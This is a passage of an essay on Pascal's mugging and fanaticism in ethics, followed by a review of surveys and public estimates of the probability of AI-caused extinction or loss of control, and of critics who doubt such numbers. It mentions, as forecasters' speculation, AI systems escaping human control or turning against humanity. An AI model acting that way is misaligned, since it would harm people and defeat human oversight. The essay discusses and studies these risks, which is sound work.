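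Now pick any target for the total value of history, and compare how each option improves the chance of reaching it:

- Saving one life makes the difference only if history would otherwise fall short by less than one life's worth of value. If your uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough, the chance of such a near miss could be below one in a billion.
- The gamble makes the difference if it pays off and history would otherwise fall short by any amount up to its enormous prize. If history has an even chance of falling short, that comes to about one in two million.

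If your uncertainty has the right shape, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every possible target. It is then the better choice under stochastic dominance, a principle that is much weaker than maximizing expected value and allows people to be very averse to risk. Your uncertainty about ancient Egypt would therefore require you to take a gamble you could otherwise refuse.

Wilkinson then moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley civilization, which archaeologists know less about. Suppose years of research could establish exactly how good or bad life there was. Whatever the research found, it would remove your uncertainty, and you would again think the gamble is no better than saving a life. You know this before starting, but until you do the research, you have to prefer the gamble. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. You could avoid it by letting your ranking depend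 on the answer, but then what you should do today would depend on how good or bad life was in the Bronze Age.

The argument depends on an unusual kind of uncertainty, in which extreme values are far more likely than on a bell curve. Wilkinson admits that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out such uncertainty there. He cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that our uncertainty about how many planets have life is of the right kind, at least for gambles with odds of one in a billion or better.

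Wilkinson's complaint that his opponents can predict their own changes of mind also applies to the fanatics he defends, though only with gambles whose possible prizes have no upper limit. A fanatic offered two separate St Petersburg gambles knows that whatever she wins from the first, she will want to swap it for the second. Yet before she learns the result of the first, she has no reason to prefer the second.

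### Greaves and MacAskill's tentative defence

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves an expected 10^18 × 10^-12 = 10^6 lives, a thousand times as many, but almost certainly the thousand people will die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill agree that saving the thousand seems at least permissible. They regard the worry about relying on such tiny probabilities as "one of the most plausible ways" their argument might fail.

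Greaves and MacAskill cautiously suggest, citing Beckstead and Thomas, that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism may be too great. They also doubt that a whole society needs to be fanatical to put the far future first. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against risks of about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. They are less confident about individual donors, whose chances may be "problematically small".

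Fanaticism removes one objection to betting on the far future, but it doesn't tell a donor which bet to make. It implies that some payoff would justify acting on a chance of 10^-20, though the payoff available may be too small. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, a 10^-20 chance of saving them is worth a ten-thousandth of a life, and a fanatic can turn it down. She also has to consider Wilkinson's positronium research, whose infinite payoff would beat any finite number of lives that another project might save.

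### Ignoring small probabilities

The main alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who maximize expected utility will sometimes needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", so they should ignore tiny probabilities however much is at stake.

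Wilkinson reports that Monton's case rests on the fact that we only live once. People often defend expected value by arguing that gains and losses average out over many decisions, but that doesn't help if you will die long before you win. Someone who took a one in a trillion gamble every second for 80 years would make about 2.5 billion attempts and have only a 0.25% chance of winning.

Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because how the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, and their gambles can average out even if one person's can't. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao similarly argues that, over a series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

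Both replies are convincing for moderately long odds but not for the odds that make fanaticism alarming. If ten billion people each took a gamble at the odds of the devil's last ticket every day for a century, the chance that any of them won would be about one in 15 million. Wilkinson notes that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers. But many gambles don't succeed or fail independently. If the universe has the wrong structure for positronium computing, everyone who pays for the research loses.

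Nicholas Smith, another philosopher who defends ignoring small probabilities, argues that a reasonable rule has to tolerate small errors because nobody can calculate exact probabilities for every outcome. Since everyone may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, he concludes that people should also be allowed to ignore those with a probability close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the new cutoff needs a margin of error too. If you may ignore anything below one in a million, the same reasoning lets you ignore anything below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually every outcome.

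Smith seems to prefer a cutoff that varies with the choice. When a gamble has a limited number of possible outcomes, he puts the cutoff below the least likely of them. This deals with the St Petersburg game, which has endlessly many possible prizes, but it doesn't stop a mugger, who needs only one very good outcome.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no fixed probability cutoff is right. If the cutoff is one in 100,000 and value has no upper limit, you can ignore a one in 100,000 chance of any payoff, but you must give up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff. Anyone who finds the first gamble outrageous is unlikely to accept the second. Near the cutoff, a chance of creating 10^80 lives can rank no higher than a very slightly greater chance of creating one life. They allow that a vague cutoff might reduce the problem.

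Whether a chance falls below the cutoff also depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. A half chance of ten more years of life is well above any sensible cutoff. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below it. If you count each way separately, you ignore all of them and the offer looks worthless. To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. Dividing an outcome more finely then makes no difference.

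This repair doesn't help when a risk is repeated many times. Suppose the cutoff is one in 10,000, and a worker takes a shortcut every morning that has a one in 20,000 chance of killing him. The cutoff lets him ignore the danger each morning, but over 40 years the shortcut has about a 52% chance of killing him. He would get a sensible answer by treating all the mornings as one decision, but then he needs a rule for which decisions belong together, and the cutoff doesn't supply one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude small risks also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. The worker, for example, would pay nothing to make the shortcut ten times safer.

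Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, even if the cutoff varies with context. Cutoffs still make sense as a habit for people with limited time, but they don't provide a principle for deciding when a small chance stops mattering.

### Balfour's pint of beer

In Balfour's dialogue, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. He says that a secret organization is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes the beer is also the only place close to a vaccine, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the story about the brewery one in a million. The stranger has brought some reading on the long-term future, including Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future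 lives:

- 10^-9 × 10^-6 = 10^-15, the chance that the pint saves humanity
- 10^-15 × 10^16 lives = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, which reduces the figure to a tenth of a life. The mugger values this at 200 days (a tenth of his 20,000-day lifetime is actually 2,000), and Pascal buys the pint.

The stake in Balfour's mugging comes from published research that many people find reasonable, so the mugger needs no magic powers. But it also means he can't raise his offer when Pascal doubts him. If Pascal had given the brewery story a probability of one in a trillion, which doesn't seem too low, the pint would have been worth about three minutes of life. Pascal loses because he chooses generous probabilities, as his ancestor did in Bostrom's dialogue.

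The second half of the dialogue is harder to answer. The mugger warns Pascal that the future of humanity will now mug him all day long, since anything he does might slightly change the risk of extinction. If he drives to one shop, he will pass a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop is dangerous too, because its bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a rash mood. He hopes that such possibilities cancel out, but the mugger replies, as Yudkowsky did to his readers in 2007, that they would have to cancel exactly. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of 10^-16 in the risk of extinction counts for as much as one life.

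Greaves and MacAskill think that unpredictable effects of this kind plausibly cancel out in everyday choices. They contrast these choices with projects aimed at a particular danger, where it would be too pessimistic to think the project as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is a reasonable way to distinguish research on a danger from a trip to the shops. But Pascal's inability to tell which of his two stories is more likely doesn't make them equally likely. If he keeps to his rule, he has to find out which shop is safer for humanity before he can buy his groceries, and he has no way to do that.

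## What probabilities AI researchers have stated, and whether they rose

Working on a danger that has a one in ten chance of happening can be justified without a Pascal's wager. AI researchers, forecasters and company executives have publicly estimated the risk from AI since at least 2008. The typical survey answer was about 5% in the earliest poll and about 5% again in 2023, which gives little support to the common belief that the estimates were once tiny and rose as AI improved. The bigger change is in who states estimates publicly, though some prominent people have also raised theirs.

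### Estimates from 2008 to 2013

In 2013, Bostrom cited an informal poll taken at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, and the median for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

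In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen asked what range of probabilities someone could defend for the Singularity happening within 100 years, while admitting how little anybody understands about intelligence. He used the science fiction author Vernor Vinge's description of the Singularity. He worked out the range without polling anyone, by multiplying the probabilities of three necessary steps, each of which depends on the one before.

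| Step | Reasonable person | Moderate person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People build computers of at least human intelligence | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| If so, the computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| If so, the world changes beyond recognition | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

Nielsen thought that anyone who went much below these ranges was claiming knowledge that nobody had. He said he would struggle to take seriously someone who gave the first step a 1% chance. A reader objected that the answer depends on how many steps you list. If you split the last step in two and let each half go as low as 20%, the bottom of the reasonable range falls from 0.2% to 0.04%.

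A Singularity wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe. If the chance of it going catastrophically wrong were one in ten, Nielsen's moderate person would put the overall risk between about 0.1% and 5%. Even the low end is far above one in a billion.

Some AI researchers were already giving high numbers in 2011. That year, a LessWrong interviewer asked Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, about the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI arrives. Legg said it was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

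Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted in 2025). They got 170 answers from four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on human-level AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors, of whom 29 replied. Respondents assumed that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 18% to the worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average was 8% among the most cited authors and 24% among people from the conferences on human-level AI.

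These are means, which a few very high answers can pull up. When respondents to the same survey named the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing, the median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because they could answer as late as the year 5000 but no earlier than 2012. Risk estimates can't be lower than zero, so when most of them are low, the mean is usually well above the median.

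### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, and received 352, 738 and 2,778 responses respectively. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical in the three years, so the results are easier to compare than those of most surveys.

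One question, much like Müller and Bostrom's, concerned machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median probability of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

AI Impacts later added questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It assigned each respondent one version at random. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these answers for 2023:

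| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The first and third versions were also in the 2022 survey, and their medians were the same that year.

The last row doesn't fit with the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction and so can't be likelier than all of them together. Different people answered each version of the question, and perhaps the idea of losing control made the danger easier to imagine. The answers seem to have shifted by about five percentage points with the wording, but not at all over a year of remarkable progress in AI.

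The means are higher than the medians because a large minority gave high estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the 2023 result that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. For an expected value calculation, someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, about 16% for the first version. The median better reflects what an ordinary AI researcher thinks.

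Critics have questioned who answers these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes AI Impacts' poll as part of effective altruism's preoccupation with speculative dangers. The article also reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined to take part because of the questions. If many sceptics did the same, the published medians are too high.

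Grace replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% answered, compared with 4% in a similar survey by other researchers. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone left when the questions about extinction appeared. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

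That last result is good evidence that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. We don't know what the 85% who didn't respond would have answered, but they would have to differ sharply from respondents who had barely considered the subject to change the median much. The answers from those respondents are evidence against the claim that people in the field regard the danger as absurd, though not strong evidence that the risk is 5%.

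The same surveys did find a large change in when researchers expect advanced AI. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, and by 2059 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, little more than a year later, the date was 2047, but the median risk estimate hadn't changed.

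### Experts against superforecasters

The widest disagreement appeared in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. Between June and October 2022 the institute brought together 89 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts on particular dangers. They forecast long-term risks, argued with one another and had rewards for both accuracy and persuasion. The main measure was a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. For extinction, the population had to fall below 5,000. The medians for AI were:

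| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. People who choose to study a danger are more likely to think it serious, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. But the superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and it isn't obvious that their skill extends to forecasts about 2100.

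Their forecasting records since then haven't settled which group deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall.

The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work through their differences. At the end, the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved far. A person's estimate evidently depends much more on which group they belong to than on the arguments they heard that year.

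*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of AI Impacts' first extinction question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper mentions the passage of time as one possible reason for the difference, but also that the audience selected itself and that its question added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded. Because the two surveys asked different people, the difference does not show that the risk tripled.

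### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Other researchers have supplied some of the missing information, though most measured something other than the probability of extinction.

A University College London team polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025). About 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team also asked them an open question about what worried them most. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that AI researchers mostly aren't concerned about that threat.

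The poll's results are closer to AI Impacts' findings than they seem. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, that it will probably do more good than harm, and that misinformation is a more immediate worry. The poll shows that extinction isn't what most researchers think of first, but not how likely they think it is.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and gave a low p(doom), and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control and gave a high p(doom). Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had a similar disagreement about tools and agents in 2012.

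In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds. The anonymity was meant to limit the influence of personal interests, and participants could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning (University of Queensland, 2026). According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave a one in five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions.

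That number is alarming, but it isn't a p(doom), because the "catastrophic" level on the study's severity scale, which MIT FutureTech published, starts at one million deaths. Extinction would be about 8,000 times worse in deaths alone. The study is more relevant to whether AI is dangerous than to whether it threatens humanity's whole future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the newest figures for a global catastrophe. It reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. The institute again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, but it asked for forecasts under different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at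 mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity had died. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

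Amateur forecasters give lower numbers for the worst case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, since updated) reports forecasts from Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from its users. In March 2026, the mean probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points.

In a survey that the press reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The result can't be converted into a probability, because people can want a slowdown for many reasons, but it would be odd for them to want one if they thought the danger was one in a billion.

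### What prominent individuals have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, and signatories may have had figures as different as 1% and 50% in mind, but hardly anyone would rank a one-in-a-billion danger with nuclear war.

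Many of the same people have also given numbers, though not for the same event:

| Person | Estimate | When | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | about 50% | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | about 20% | July 2023 | AI turns out catastrophic |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | December 2023 | "Doom" |
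| Grady Booch, software engineer | about 0% | December 2023 | "Doom" |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | 2024 | Extinction within three decades |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | 50% | October 2026 | "Doom", if anyone creates superintelligence |

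Bengio explained roughly how he reached his estimate. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that either the AI or the people using it would then turn it against humanity. Multiplying those figures gives more than 25%, which is higher than his estimate, so he must have allowed for something else. In June 2024, Hinton said his own impression was above 50%, but he lowered it to 10–20% after taking into account what other people thought.

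LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known of those who give a low probability. He called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. At asteroid odds of about one in a million per century, that would put the risk from AI at least a hundred times lower than the 0.01% people usually quote. Booch compared it with the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move into one corner and suffocate him. That probability is small enough that anyone who agrees with Booch can fairly call the worry about AI Pascalian.

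It isn't rare for experts to doubt that AI will cause human extinction. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. But "no" could mean a probability of 1% or one in a trillion, and few sceptics have given a figure.

### The argument of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening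 within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger was talking about future systems. Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the current risk low.

The exchange reached far more people than any survey had. Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Fortune (2026) put the figure above 150 million a day later. Axios described how the esoteric debate over p(doom) had spread to lawmakers, investors and the general public, who wanted to know why companies were racing to build something their own staff thought might kill everyone. A subheading in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared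 Hubinger's number with the New York Jets' slightly better chance of reaching the 2026 playoffs. The comparison is fair, since nobody thinks a bet at such odds requires a Pascalian argument.

Other researchers supported the warning. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neel Nanda, a DeepMind research scientist, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

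These estimates are well above those the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave three months earlier. Hubinger put the chance that every human would die within ten years at more than 10%. The median panellist, even assuming rapid progress, put the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050 at 5%. Hubinger knows more than most panellists about how advanced models behave, but he also chose a career in preventing this disaster. Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" is too broad for the evidence, because the claim is clearly true of some senior people at the leading companies but nobody has shown that it is true of most of them.

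### Whether the numbers rose

The best way to test whether researchers' estimates rose is to ask similar people the same question in different years. AI Impacts did this in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% each time. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Researchers then expected human-level AI much sooner, but their median estimate of the danger did not rise.

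Estimates could have risen without changing the median, though. If every respondent above 5% had doubled their estimate, the median would still have been 5%. The 2023 survey is also three years old, so it doesn't measure how researchers reacted to models that can do days of skilled work on their own.

The institute's two sets of forecasts use the same definition of a catastrophe, so they allow a rougher comparison over a later period. In 2022 the median domain expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. In 2026 the median expert gave 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, so an overall estimate would probably be between those two figures and below the one from 2022. Because the experts were different people and the later questions were conditional on the speed of progress, this isn't good evidence that estimates fell, though it is some evidence against a large rise.

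The conditional forecasts also show how estimates of the overall risk could rise without anyone changing their mind about how dangerous slow or rapid progress would be. If those are the only two possibilities and an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate for 2100 is (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%), or 3.6%. If she later raises that chance to 60%, her estimate rises to 6.8%. Something like this may be happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 in the nine months to spring 2026. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest, and they concern the size of the impact rather than the harm.

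Several people changed their minds a lot. In 2011, Amodei did not name AI among the existential risks he took seriously, but in 2025 he gave a 25% chance of a very bad outcome. Hendrycks's estimate rose from about 20% to 80% in two years. Hinton had once assumed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, and he left Google in 2023 after deciding they might be much closer. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that if transformative AI arrived very soon, he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. All of them had followed the subject closely, and Amodei and Karnofsky had started out as critics of arguments from tiny probabilities.

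A list of researchers who have grown more worried is a poor way to measure whether estimates rose overall, because reporters cover famous scientists who become alarmed but not those who become slightly less worried. They also didn't report it as news when Toby Ord, who had put the risk from AI over the next century at 10% in 2020, gave the same figure in 2023.

The clearest change is that more prominent people now state a number. Around 2010, those who did were mostly SI's staff and supporters, along with a few researchers like Legg who answered when asked. By 2026 they included two of the three Turing Award winners for neural networks, the head of a leading AI company and the person in charge of its alignment research. Sceptics can therefore no longer dismiss the danger on the grounds that no serious computer scientist believes in it, as they might have in 2012. Karnofsky had hesitated for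 years over the lack of support from experts, and Matthews later said that sceptics like him had trusted institutional consensus too much.

The prestige of the people giving estimates matters less for the size of the risk, because their estimates are still guesses. Hubinger's 10% estimate is not much higher than the 7% in Anna Salamon's talk at SI, which was for a narrower claim about saving the world. The public has mostly heard the same range of numbers from more eminent people.

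So the probabilities that researchers stated in the past were not tiny, whatever one thinks of their reasons. Even the sceptics in the institute's follow-up study gave a probability of 0.12%, or about one in 830. That is close to the 0.1% that Yudkowsky said he was usually happy to ignore in a one-off case, but more than ten million times the threshold of 10^-10 that *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* suggests. A critic who still calls the baseline risk Pascalian has to agree with Booch and explain why the median AI researcher is wrong by a factor of many millions.

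## Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

Few critics go as far as Booch. Now that estimates of 5% or 10% are common, sceptics more often object that the numbers have no basis. Some still call the worry about AI Pascalian when they mean this. Advocates then answer that 10% is not tiny, which does not address whether the estimate is justified.

Pascal's argument works with any probability above zero, however poor the reasons for it, which is what these sceptics dislike. Someone can reasonably object to choosing laws or careers based on a poorly supported probability, even if that probability is 10%.

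Szabo and Matthews had complained about invented probabilities, mostly small ones. In 2024 two computer scientists at Princeton made the same complaint about large ones.

### No reference class, no theory and no record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction from AI to one of an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence of the alien landing, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI forecast deserves the same response. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise or a guide for companies, but object to governments using them, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation and the forecasters can't supply one.

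The usual way to justify a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects such a count to give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

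A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and assume that a machine of equal ability needs about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the machine.

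Without past cases or a theory to work from, a forecaster can only offer a judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate of extinction risk was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. The written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

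Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events can be trusted. They say that skill at calling elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings, and that exaggerating the chances of rare events barely affects a record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one forecast in a hundred, and each error barely changes the score. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

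The numbers are that large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. That is still far more than anyone answers, so we can't use a forecaster's record to decide whether to believe 1% or one in a million. But we can use it to identify someone who habitually gives 10% to things that never happen. If 50 independent events each really had a 10% chance, there would be only about a half per cent chance that none of them happened. This test helps us judge people who give estimates like Hubinger's, although a forecaster who is right about other 10% events could still be wrong about this one.

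Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment within the AI safety community. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Worried people may choose to study the subject, or studying it may make people worried. If the second is true, the less informed experts are the ones giving biased answers.

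### The critics of September 2026

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% drew the same complaint from people in the software industry. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that when an alignment lead gives such a number, the public takes it for an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and Hubinger left college only in 2019. Gold was happy for researchers to warn people and explain what could go wrong, as long as they didn't attach a number.

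Listeners can misunderstand numerical probabilities, but words are no clearer. Axios noted that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and called herself a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. A "serious risk", however, could mean one in ten or one in a million. The argument about Pascal's wager lasted as long as it did partly because the Singularity Institute said only that the probability was "not tiny".

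The software engineer Bryan Cantrill criticised the scenarios behind the number. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he complained that Coxon had mentioned attacks on infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without explaining how either would happen. He added that Coxon was not an expert on infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction. Cantrill thought that people with technical knowledge must be especially careful when they raise an alarm, because the public trusts them. On a podcast, he asked for a biologist's opinion.

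In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted a different kind of evidence, such as emails showing leaders ignoring warnings, or a project that somebody could stop. Such emails could show that a company was reckless, but they would do little to establish whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

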